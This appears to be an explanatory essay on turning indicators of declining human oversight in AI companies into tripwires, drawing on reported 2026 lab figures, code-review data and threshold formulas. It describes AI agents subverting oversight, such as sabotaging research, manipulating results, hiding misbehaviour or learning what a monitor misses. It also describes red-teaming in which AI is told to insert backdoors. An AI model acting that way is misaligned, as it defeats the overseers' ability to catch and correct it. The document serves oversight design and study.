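# Turning measures of declining human oversight of AI into tripwires that prompt action

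## Why a measured decline in human oversight may prompt no action

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means understanding what an AI system or AI-driven process does and using that understanding to control it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to research and development inside AI companies, where an actor has oversight to the extent that they understand the work and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written output for errors. Oversight requires both understanding and control, so an engineer who approves a change she cannot explain is hardly overseeing it, and a colleague who understands the change but has no power to block it is not overseeing it either.

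The amount of oversight needed depends on what there is to oversee, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even when people review as much as before, because AI systems produce more code and experiments per week or because each decision carries higher stakes. Researchers who stop writing code themselves may also lose the hands-on knowledge they used to spot errors. But automation could also narrow the gap, since it may free researchers' time for checking, AI agents leave extensive logs, and more capable models may make fewer mistakes than people do. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which of these effects will dominate. They add that a company with ample capacity for oversight may still forgo it to save money.

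An *indicator* is a quantity measured repeatedly to track oversight or the need for it. An indicator alone doesn't oblige anyone to act at any particular time. A *tripwire* is an indicator with a rule for when it fires and an action agreed on in advance.

In this invented example, a laboratory tracks its *reviewed share*, the percentage of AI-written changes to its training code that a human has reviewed and can explain. The share starts at 80% and falls by 2 points a quarter, reaching 72% after one year, 40% after five years and zero after ten. If the laboratory makes 1,000 such changes a quarter, the number that no human has reviewed and can explain starts at 200 a quarter and rises by 20 each quarter. Someone who compares this quarter with the last sees only a 2-point drop, which a holiday or a large release could account for. The managers will usually have a plausible explanation, and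 it may well be true.

### Losing influence through sensible steps

The same pattern across a whole society is called *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to the economy, culture and the state.

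Kulveit and colleagues first ask why these systems serve people tolerably well today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because nobody has seen its absence. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has more reason to educate them and keep their cooperation than one funded by oil revenue, and they cite such oil-funded "rentier states" as a partial precedent. AI that can replace human labour and judgement would weaken both the steering and the dependence at once.

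Each step towards that outcome can make sense to whoever takes it. A firm that keeps strict human oversight works more slowly and at higher cost than a rival that hands more decisions to AI. A ministry automates because the service improves. Individuals may find an AI adviser more patient than a human one. Even if no AI system plots anything and every system follows its instructions correctly, the overall result can drift away from what people want.

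Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice the decline, they may not be able to use one institution to correct another, because the institutions are subject to the same pressures and can pass the problem to one another. For example, a state could tax AI profits and distribute the money to citizens who have lost their wages. This would support the citizens but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Conventional measures may also fail to show the decline, because in the milder version of the scenario, output and living standards rise while human influence over the economy shrinks.

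This argument rests on reasoning and historical parallels; Kulveit and colleagues do not measure a loss of influence. A sceptic will probably object most to the claim that competition displaces those who refuse to replace humans with AI. Nuclear regulators require licensed human operators, and when a rule binds every competitor, none can gain an advantage by removing the human. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rules can help but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because costlier rules create a stronger incentive to evade them and countries that decline to adopt them may pull ahead. They do think that intervention is possible now.

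An oversight tripwire needs only a modest part of this argument, that a series of individually reasonable steps can add up to a result nobody would have chosen in one go. The invented laboratory is an example that requires no theory of the state. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another, in which commanders replace human operators with faster systems and the small losses of control go undetected until people have already ceded authority.

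### The boiling frog

Writers on the subject often use the story of the frog that sits in slowly heated water until it dies. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes catastrophes caused by a single decisive event from those in which smaller disruptions compound over time, and calls the second kind a boiling-frog scenario.

The boiling frog story is false as biology. The physicist Baird (2012) explains in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* that a frog will try to jump out once the water becomes uncomfortably hot, however slowly the temperature rises. Some German experimenters in the 1870s reported that frogs stayed in the water under very slow heating, but modern zoologists reject the story. It is therefore no evidence that people miss slow change, and the worry about organisations needs other support.

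*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives several reasons why slowly accumulating harm attracts less attention than a disaster. Investigators can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but a gradual shift in how much someone relies on the chatbot may leave no comparable trace. The causes of such a shift are also hard to separate, because the people and the organisation were changing anyway. Finally, anyone measuring a slow change must first choose an outcome, a time span and a baseline, and others can dispute each choice.

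Li and colleagues' position paper is about people who talk to AI assistants and draws on social media research, so it offers mechanisms to look for but no findings about laboratories. Those mechanisms apply easily enough to the invented laboratory, where no single unreviewed change is decisive. The fall in the reviewed share coincides with new hires, new tools and a bigger codebase, and someone can always propose a different way of counting that share.

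They also warn against inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because no sampled output was unacceptable. A laboratory makes the same mistake if it concludes that its review process is sound because no unreviewed change has yet caused an incident. They add that change is not harm in itself, and that anyone who alleges harm must specify the bad outcome. For the reviewed share, that means naming a *floor*, the value below which people judge that oversight no longer works.

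### Why people want a line

AI companies and their critics had already turned to discrete thresholds for a different problem. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, among others, proposed that developers pause when certain conditions arise. Holden Karnofsky helped develop related ideas that year and set them out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability would need. If one of its models turns out to have the capability, then the developer must have those safeguards ready, and it holds back deployment or further development for as long as they are missing.

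In the Carnegie Endowment primer's worked example, the "if" is a *tripwire capability*, here the ability to advise a malicious actor so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Nobody can test this capability directly, so evaluators use easier tasks as stand-ins, and a developer can leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. By the time the primer appeared, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to have something similar.

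Much of the appeal of thresholds is that people can agree on them in advance. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year and someone who expects it never can sign the same text, since the second person expects to pay for little more than the tests. A threshold also replaces a vague duty of care with a question that an outsider can check. The primer envisages qualified external auditors doing this checking, followed by regulation, arguing that voluntary promises are unlikely to restrain companies that see a large commercial opportunity. A regulator can enforce "no deployment above this level without these safeguards" far more easily than "take oversight seriously".

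All these thresholds were based on what a model could do. Karnofsky (2024) took the same approach in a second Carnegie piece that December. According to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others made a similar recommendation in *Science* in 2024. They wanted commitments to take effect when developers find "red-line capabilities" in frontier systems. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) reviewed the approaches that make pauses or mitigations conditional. They found that the conditions had been technical qualities of the output, such as dangerous-capability evaluations or evidence of misalignment, and had not included whether the people in charge still understood the work.

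### A sharp line on a smooth slope

A laboratory that wants to use the device for oversight runs into the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, which applies to the reviewed share as follows.

1. A reviewed share of 80% is adequate.
2. If some share is adequate, a share 2 points lower is adequate too.
3. Therefore a share of 0% is adequate.

Each use of step 2 sounds harmless, but forty uses take the figure from 80% to zero. That conclusion is absurd, so step 2 must fail somewhere. Evidence can narrow down where it fails, for instance by showing that missed errors climb steeply over some range, but it is unlikely to single out 60% over 58% or 62%. Any exact *trigger level*, the value at which the tripwire fires, is therefore partly a convention.

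Suppose the invented laboratory sets its trigger level at 60%. When the share slips from 60.5% to 59.5%, a manager can correctly object that nothing of substance has changed. The share can also fall from 80% to 62% over nine quarters while every quarterly report truthfully states that it is above the trigger level. People who would otherwise have worried about that 18-point fall may not, because the share has not yet reached the level at which they agreed to act.

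Having no threshold is worse than having a somewhat wrong one, at least if the incentives are as Kulveit and colleagues describe. At each quarterly meeting, the laboratory can act now, which delays a release, or wait, which lets the reviewed share fall by another 2 percentage points. The delay is immediate and someone at the meeting will have to answer for it, while a 2-point drop seems tolerable. The same is true the next quarter, so the laboratory can choose to wait forty times in a row without anyone ever deciding to give up review. If it sets a threshold beforehand, it can have the argument when no release depends on the answer. This helps even if the number is somewhat wrong, just as a speed limit is useful even though nothing special happens at that exact speed.

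*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates what can happen when no thresholds are set in advance. It imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and claims that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list. The evidence is weak, since it is easy to choose thresholds in hindsight that models are known to have crossed. Still, no one is bound by such a commitment now, because it was never made.

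Concrete red lines may also miss the risk they were meant to catch. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in which participants doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it matches the original concern. For example, the share of work that people review is a very concrete measure, but it could hold steady at 80% while reviewers understood less and less of what they approved.

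The Carnegie Endowment primer raises a more basic doubt. If-then commitments may poorly suit risks that build up over many smaller incidents, because such risks may be too hard to anticipate. It suggests that noticing and reacting to risky dynamics may work better than committing in advance. This seems to me too pessimistic about the laboratory, where anyone can foresee a decline in review and count it every quarter, but where people tend to miss such changes. The doubt has more force for society at large, where Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure human influence but leave the location of the critical thresholds as an open research question.

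### The position in autumn 2026

Laboratories now publish figures on how far they have automated their own research and how they monitor it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam's remark does not establish a trend, but it describes the behaviour that a measure of how much code humans review would detect.

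Bodkin and colleagues examined the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, which include productivity, AI's role in development and how often people intervene in an agent's work. They found that none shows whether staff understand the output. The rate of intervention comes closest, but an engineer may step in because a test failed, without having read the code. Neither company had proposed a threshold at which its figures would trigger limits.

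Some people have begun to look beyond capabilities. Bodkin and colleagues mention proposals from 2026 to pace development through capability checkpoints, caps on computing power for capabilities research, and a compulsory delay before a laboratory may use a new model for its own research. Lin and co-authors have proposed a minimum level of human comprehension as a general principle. But at the start of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that required a developer to stop unless it could show that the responsible people understood what they were building.

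## Choosing oversight indicators that can carry a trigger

A laboratory has to choose what to measure before it can debate where to set a trigger level. Chan and colleagues offer fourteen metrics for companies that automate their own AI research, and a scheme for sorting them. In that scheme, the oversight gap is *oversight demand* minus *oversight achieved*. A third quantity, *oversight capacity*, is how much oversight people could carry out with the expertise, working hours and monitoring tools they have. Capacity matters for tripwire design because a company that has lost its experts can't restore oversight in the week after the tripwire fires.

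None of these quantities has a natural unit, and Chan and colleagues decline to say how much oversight is enough. Because people weigh safety against cost and research speed differently, the framework tracks changes in demand rather than its absolute level. Such measurements can show that the gap is widening, but not how wide it was to begin with. Suppose the invented laboratory's reviewed share drops from 80% to 72% in a year when its AI systems also gain access to more sensitive code. Demand has risen and achievement has fallen, so the gap has grown. But 72% may still be enough, or 80% may already have been too little. The framework supplies no trigger levels, and as Bodkin and colleagues point out, someone still has to say what value of a metric indicates excessive risk.

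### From permissions to defects

In the invented laboratory, oversight would probably decline in stages. Managers would first let AI agents make some changes without approval. Engineers would then spend less time reading what the agents produce. Errors would slip through, and weeks or months later someone would find a defect or suffer its effects. Metrics that bear on oversight measure different stages of this decline, which largely determines how much warning each can give.

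A permission list is the earliest indicator, because it changes the day managers change the rules. In it, the laboratory records which actions its AI systems may take, such as modifying production code or starting a training run, and what human approval each action requires. Practice can depart from these rules, however, since staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without looking at them. Chan and colleagues add that wider permissions do not necessarily raise the demand for oversight if AI systems have become much more reliable than people.

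The laboratory can also survey its researchers about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to scale up a training run or deploy a model. The researchers mark whether AI produced the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes, and they describe the oversight they exercised. If the laboratory attaches the survey to its sign-off forms, it can collect the answers when each decision is made. But a laboratory probably makes few such decisions in a quarter, so a trend may take a year or more to emerge. The answers are also subjective, and researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

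Tracking researchers' time gives more frequent readings, because software that sorts each researcher's screen activity into categories, including reviewing AI output, could report every week. The software can't distinguish careful reading from idle scrolling, and it misses thinking done away from the screen. Total hours also mean little unless the laboratory divides them by the amount of work reviewed. Suppose its staff spend 500 hours a quarter reviewing 1,000 AI-written changes, or 30 minutes on each. If the number of changes doubled and the hours stayed the same, each change would get 15 minutes, but a chart of total hours wouldn't show the drop.

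The laboratory can measure capacity by attacking its own oversight. In a red-teaming exercise, staff instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment or insert a backdoor in a sealed-off copy of the normal workflow, then record the percentage of attempts that the oversight systems catch. This can expose a weakness before any real attempt. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists a March 2026 red-teaming of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring in its *Featured Research*. The copy may differ from the real workflow, however, and an AI system told to misbehave may do so differently from one that misbehaves unprompted. Even a high catch rate measures only detection, and staff may still ignore the alerts.

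Subversion incidents are the real counterpart: cases in which AI systems tried to sabotage research, manipulate results or hide misbehaviour in ordinary use. The laboratory learns of an incident only when it detects one, and some attempts may never come to light. The count therefore depends on two things at once:

incidents recorded = attempts made × share of attempts detected

Suppose a laboratory records 12 attempts by AI agents to subvert oversight this year and 12 next year. If it detected 60% of attempts in the first year and 30% in the second, attempts doubled from 20 to 40 while the recorded count stayed the same. Red-teaming results could provide a rough detection rate, but it is probably too high if real attempts are better hidden than the simulated ones. People must also agree on what counts as subversion, since an agent that misread its instructions can look much like one that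 ignored them.

Defect retrospectives, the last of the six metrics, come closest to measuring the oversight gap itself. The laboratory draws a random sample of AI-generated code and analyses, notes what kind of human review each item received, and later records the defects, their severity and how long they took to surface. If defects become more common among items that received the same level of review, demand for oversight has probably risen. Recent work will look cleaner than older work because people have had less time to find its defects. Following every item for a fixed period, such as six months, removes that bias but delays each reading by that long. The tests that find defects may also catch typical human mistakes better than AI ones. Chan and colleagues recommend five of the six metrics, all but red-teaming, to companies that want to track how automation affects oversight. They expect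 defect retrospectives to require the most effort of the five, and they suggest starting with permission lists, time tracking and the survey of high-stakes decisions.

### What a trigger demands of an indicator

A *leading indicator* changes before the outcome people care about, and a *lagging indicator* changes afterwards. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics lag because they measure automation that has already happened, and that the time to intervene may have shrunk considerably by the time a trend looks worrying. METR (2026) makes a similar point about any acceleration in AI capabilities, which observers can see only once a finished model has those capabilities. Tests of how well AI performs research tasks give earlier warning of automation, but nobody can translate the scores into real-world effects very precisely.

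The same indicator can lead one event and lag another. For example, the share of code that humans review falls after managers relax the approval rules but before the resulting defects surface. Early indicators are easier to dismiss because nothing has gone wrong yet. A rise in serious defects convinces almost everyone that there is a problem, but by then the defective code may have been used in training the next model.

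Some important changes barely move any gradual measure. Chan and colleagues describe a laboratory that has automated nearly everything but still relies on humans for one activity, such as setting the research direction. Automating that activity might speed up progress dramatically while adding only a point or two to a measure of automation.

A figure can usefully inform a discussion without being fit to carry a trigger. A trigger obliges people to do something costly, and whoever bears the cost has a reason to dispute the reading. An indicator that can survive such a dispute should meet four conditions:

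- It moves before the harm does, early enough for people to respond.
- An outsider can check it against the underlying records.
- People know roughly how large its error is.
- A decline has one clear meaning.

Outside checking is difficult because much of the data is sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate data about AI's part in major decisions as highly sensitive, and data on defects, subversion incidents and permissions as moderately to highly so. Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Confidential reports would at least let regulators or auditors check the figures without publishing them.

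The error matters because the declines are small. Suppose the invented laboratory can't question reviewers about all 1,000 AI-written changes in a quarter, so it picks 100 at random and finds that a human has reviewed and can explain 72 of them. The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, four times the quarterly fall the laboratory is trying to detect. The laboratory can manage this error because it knows the margin and can shrink it with a larger sample. An error that pushes every reading in the same direction is worse, since taking more readings doesn't reduce it.

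Few indicators will meet all four conditions, and an organisation that waits for a perfect one will have no tripwire. The conditions are still worth applying, because when an indicator fails one, the failure usually suggests how to fix it.

### The measurements of September 2026

In September 2026 two leading laboratories published unusually detailed figures about their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. To measure AI's share of research, Anthropic rated its work on a six-step scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human involved. At the second-highest step AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request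 while a person supervises.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March, but the rise is steep from either month.

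The index changes early enough for a tripwire, since a laboratory can hand over work long before anything goes wrong. But it mostly measures how much work needs oversight. The definition of "leads" includes supervision, so a task counts the same whether the supervisor studied the result for a day or glanced at it. The index can therefore climb from 26% to 60% whether oversight keeps pace or collapses.

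The index's error is also hard to estimate. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Switching to a more generous rating model could raise the index with no change in how anyone works. The scale's steps may also exaggerate change, because if many tasks were just below "leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into that category. Outside checking may improve, since Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

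Anthropic's monitoring figures measure oversight more directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and that month it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review each week, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human.

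So a person sees about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Business Today puts the flagging rate at one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that a person sees roughly one in every one to two million through this process. These figures show how little of the monitoring is done by people, but they don't measure all human oversight, because engineers presumably read some of their agents' work in the ordinary course of the job.

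The number of escalated cases would make a poor trigger. If 50 is simply as many as the reviewers have time for, it will stay at 50 however many serious cases fall below the cut-off. The number of blocked actions could fall because agents behave better or because they have learned what the monitor misses. The share of actions that pass through the monitor is more promising. It is now 100%, and any fall would mean that agents are doing things the monitor does not check. An outsider could verify it from system logs. It is still a narrow indicator of human oversight, because an automated monitor can cover every action without anyone understanding the work. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes another of the company's proposed measures, the time that agent activity waits for review. Longer waits would be a fairly direct sign that demand for review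 was growing faster than capacity.

### Why a falling intervention rate is hard to read

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same shift in terms of agent runtime. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent runtime had been below total human labour, so the ratio more than tripled within about a quarter. The ratio is easy to compute, and an auditor could check it from logs. But runtime is a poor measure of work done, since an agent stuck in a loop adds to the total just as a productive one does. The ratio also doesn't measure how closely people supervise the agents.

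OpenAI's figures on intervention bear more directly on that question. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That is reassuring in one way, because it suggests people were still involved in the harder work. A laboratory might reasonably consider a tripwire that prompts action if this rate falls too far.

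The trouble is that two very different changes produce the same fall. An intervention generally requires an agent to go wrong and a person to notice. Leaving aside interventions for other reasons, such as a researcher changing her mind:

intervention rate = share of tasks needing correction × share of those that people notice

The errors that get through are the tasks that needed correction and did not receive it. With invented numbers, the two explanations for a halved intervention rate look like this:

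| Invented case | Tasks needing correction | Share of those noticed | Intervention rate | Errors missed, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 80% | 60% | 15% |
| Better agents | 37.5% | 80% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Less attentive people | 75% | 40% | 30% | 45% |

The intervention rate is 30% in both of the later cases, but missed errors are six times as common when people have stopped paying attention. A trigger that fires when the rate falls below 40% would fire in both, penalising the laboratory with better agents as well as the one whose staff had stopped paying attention. If managers learned to ignore the trigger after a few false alarms, it would be useless when attention did lapse.

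OpenAI's task selection makes the ambiguity worse. It used an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. If neither the researcher nor the classifier detects a flaw, the task can count as a success that needed no help.

Measuring how many errors people miss can help explain a fall in the intervention rate. Each quarter, a second engineer could re-examine a random sample of tasks in which nobody intervened and count the errors. If interventions fall while missed errors stay low, the agents have probably improved, but if missed errors climb, people have probably stopped noticing them. This review takes engineers' time, so a laboratory in a hurry may prefer to track only the intervention rate.

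Other declines that seem encouraging can also be read two ways. OpenAI reports fewer posts in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. It also reports that attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and that one team stopped holding them. OpenAI links this to agents' skill at solving infrastructure problems, which is plausible. The declines may also mean that fewer people learn how the infrastructure works by fixing it for colleagues, and that oversight capacity is shrinking. OpenAI describes some of its indicators as easy to gather but hard to interpret.

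### Code review in 224 organisations

The laboratories' internal review records are private, but many AI developers publish code on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes and comment on one another's work. Bodkin and colleagues used these public records to look for a decline in human attention. They examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents left detectable traces, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The number of accepted changes ranged from about 54,000 to 162,000 a quarter.

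For each change, they recorded whether someone other than its author had reviewed it and how many comments human reviewers had left on specific lines. They counted only activity within eight weeks of submission, so that recent changes had as much time to be reviewed as older ones. To identify AI-written changes, they looked for coding-tool signatures, the names of known AI accounts and the standard labels that some tools add to their changes. They set apart 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter. They call these "fleet operators" because the accounts use automation to submit changes in bulk.

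Their headline finding is that human comments per thousand lines of code roughly halved. The share of changes that anyone reviewed barely moved among ordinary contributors whose work showed no sign of AI. Adding up the monthly counts of Bodkin and colleagues gives these quarterly figures:

| | January–March 2024 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 50,406 | 145,044 |
| Share reviewed by a human, no AI detected | 77.5% | 78.6% |
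| Share reviewed, AI detected | no such changes | 70.5% |
| Share reviewed, fleet operators | 49.3% | 22.3% |
| Share reviewed, all changes | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | 3.96 | 1.89 |
| Comments per reviewed change, no AI detected | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| Lines per reviewed change, no AI detected | 366 | 597 |

Reviewers left about 22% fewer comments on each change, while the average change grew by about 63%. In proportional terms, larger changes account for about two thirds of the fall in comments per line, and fewer comments per change account for the rest. Reviewers seem to have kept up much of their effort per change while the amount of code in each change grew. This fits the idea of an oversight gap in which demand for oversight grows faster than the oversight achieved, rather than the idea that reviewers stopped caring.

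Even that reading depends on what the extra lines contain. The researchers included generated files and code copied from elsewhere in their line counts, and reviewers have little reason to comment on either. If AI tools produce more of such material, comments per line will fall even if reviewers pay as much attention as before to the code that matters. Human reviewers may also leave routine remarks to AI reviewers, whose comments the study excluded. Most changes received no line-by-line comments, and among accounts other than fleet operators, only 20% to 26% received any.

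The overall share reviewed fell from about 76% to 69% because the mix of repositories changed. Among the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, the share was about 76% in early 2024 and 78% in spring 2026. Comments per thousand lines roughly halved in this stable group as well, so that result doesn't depend on newcomers. A laboratory that acquires a team with looser review habits could similarly mistake the drop in its average for a decline among existing staff, although the code would still be unreviewed in either case. Across the whole study, the number of accepted changes that no other human had reviewed rose from about 12,000 in early 2024 to about 45,000 in spring 2026.

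AI detection is another weak point. By the end of the study, about 17% of changes showed traces of AI. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because some tools leave no trace and some ways of merging code erase it. Changes with "no AI detected" therefore probably include a lot of AI-written code, so comparing the groups is weak evidence of how reviewers treat AI work. Public projects also differ from closed laboratories, where researchers have different incentives and may check code without leaving comments.

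Comment density meets some of the conditions for a trigger. Outsiders can check it by recomputing it from public records, and its sampling error is small. It probably also changes before defects appear. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which participation in code review predicted defects after release. But a decline can mean several things, and they warn against treating a change in the figure as proof of poor understanding, or a stable figure as proof of good understanding. They use such figures to help auditors decide where to look, and base the pass-or-fail judgement on questioning people about their work.

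They also suggest measures drawn from records of people's exchanges with AI agents, such as how specific people's instructions are, how often they probe an agent's reasoning and how long they spend inspecting its output. These measures might track attention more closely than comments do as laboratories move away from traditional code review. Most require internal data, and nobody has piloted them.

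### Asking the staff

Asking people directly takes less effort. Chan and colleagues include staff surveys among their metrics, and Anthropic relied on one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of autonomy.

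METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer, so no one could use the answers to operate a trigger set at, say, 10%.

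METR also found features of the survey that could bias the answers in one direction. The introduction described the survey as a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave answers other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone. But if only the people who give worrying answers have to explain them, corrections will tend to lower the risk estimate.

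The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered "no" unprompted, as many as 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, given its earlier randomised trials with software developers. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for risks below 1%. It also asked for earlier signals, such as spending on the inputs to AI research.

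METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. So the survey's result may well have been correct. But a tripwire needs a measure that would have produced a different result if the risk had been high, and a questionnaire with these features might not have.

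The episode also shows the limits of outside checking. METR saw confidential material but received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### The reviewed share as a candidate

The invented laboratory's reviewed share, the percentage of changes that someone has reviewed and can explain, compares fairly well with these examples. It should fall before defects appear. An outsider can check it by picking changes at random, finding the reviewer and asking for an explanation, and the sampling error is easy to calculate. It also avoids the worst ambiguity of the intervention rate, because better agents alone do not lower the reviewed share.

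The share of code changes that people review can still fall for a harmless reason. If an agent starts submitting hundreds of spelling corrections that nobody reviews, the share drops even though oversight of the important code is unchanged. The laboratory could measure the share separately for changes that affect training, security or monitoring, and attach the trigger to that figure. It would have to fix the categories in advance, because a manager might otherwise reclassify unreviewed changes as trivial to avoid setting off the trigger.

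If the laboratory dropped the words "and can explain" to make the indicator easier to measure, it could miss a decline in how closely people review changes. Software can count reviews automatically, but someone has to sit down with engineers to test their explanations. In the GitHub repositories active throughout the study, the share of changes with a human review was slightly higher in 2026 than in 2024, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half.

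## Setting the level at which a trigger fires

To use the reviewed share as a trigger, the laboratory must choose the level at which the trigger fires. It should first name the state it wants to avoid, then estimate the floor below which that state becomes likely, and then work back from the floor to find out how early it must act. It should set the trigger level only after these steps, rather than start with a number that sounds reasonable, such as two thirds.

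People must be able to recognise the bad state when they see it. "Loss of oversight" is too vague, because two managers could look at the same quarter and disagree about whether it had happened. The invented laboratory might write instead: "A serious flaw enters a training run, and nobody on the staff understands the code well enough to find it before the next run begins." Suppose it judges this likely once the reviewed share drops below 50%. For a falling indicator, the trigger level is then:

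trigger level = floor + (rate of decline × response time) + measurement error

The middle term is needed because the share keeps falling while people respond. The invented laboratory's response time is three quarters. Up to one quarter can pass before the next reading, managers take another to check the figure and agree on what to do, and a third quarter passes before extra reviewers or a slower release schedule make a difference. One quarter is a modest allowance for that last step, since Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months as a reasonable time for a team to re-establish its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves.

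The error term allows for a reading that is too high. If the error is 4 points, a reported 60% could be a true share of 56%. The trigger level is 50 + (2 × 3) + 4 = 60% if the share declines by 2 points a quarter, and 50 + (6 × 3) + 4 = 72% if it declines by 6 points a quarter.

To keep the error down to 4 points when the share is near 60%, the laboratory would have to question reviewers about roughly 370 of its 1,000 AI-written changes each quarter. If it questioned them about only 100, the error would be about 9 points and the trigger level would have to rise to 65%. If the share were falling by 2 points a quarter, the smaller sample would make the laboratory act two and a half quarters sooner.

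### How fast a decline a fixed level can handle

A laboratory that sets a 60% threshold in its policy also implicitly makes an assumption about speed. The last column of this table shows how far the true share could fall before the response took effect if the reading that triggered the tripwire was 4 points too high.

| Decline per quarter (invented) | Trigger level needed | Lowest true share if the level stays at 60% |
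|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 57% | 53% |
| 2 points | 60% | 50% |
| 4 points | 66% | 44% |
| 6 points | 72% | 38% |

The fastest decline that a fixed level can handle is:

fastest safe decline = (trigger level − floor − measurement error) ÷ response time

For a level of 60%, this comes to 2 points a quarter, so the policy should read "60%, for declines of up to 2 points a quarter". Responding faster may be less burdensome than raising the level. If the laboratory could respond in one quarter instead of three, 60% would be safe for declines of up to 6 points a quarter.

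The laboratory would do better to set the level for the fastest decline it wants protection against, and watch separately for anything faster. If it instead recalculated the level every quarter from the latest rate of decline, measurement error would make the level jump around. The rate is the difference between two readings, each with an error of 4 points, so its own error is nearly 6 points. Multiplying the rate by three, to cover three quarters, raises the error to about 17 points.

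### When the indicator rises

Some indicators get worse by rising. The laboratory then sets a ceiling and subtracts:

trigger level = ceiling − (rate of increase × response time) − measurement error

Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, or about 4 points a month if the rise was linear. Suppose a laboratory with those figures wanted AI to lead no more than 50% of its research, a ceiling invented for this example, and needed six months to respond. At that rate, the index would rise by about 25 points in six months, so the trigger would have to be set at about 25%, or lower to allow for error. The index had already reached 25% by August.

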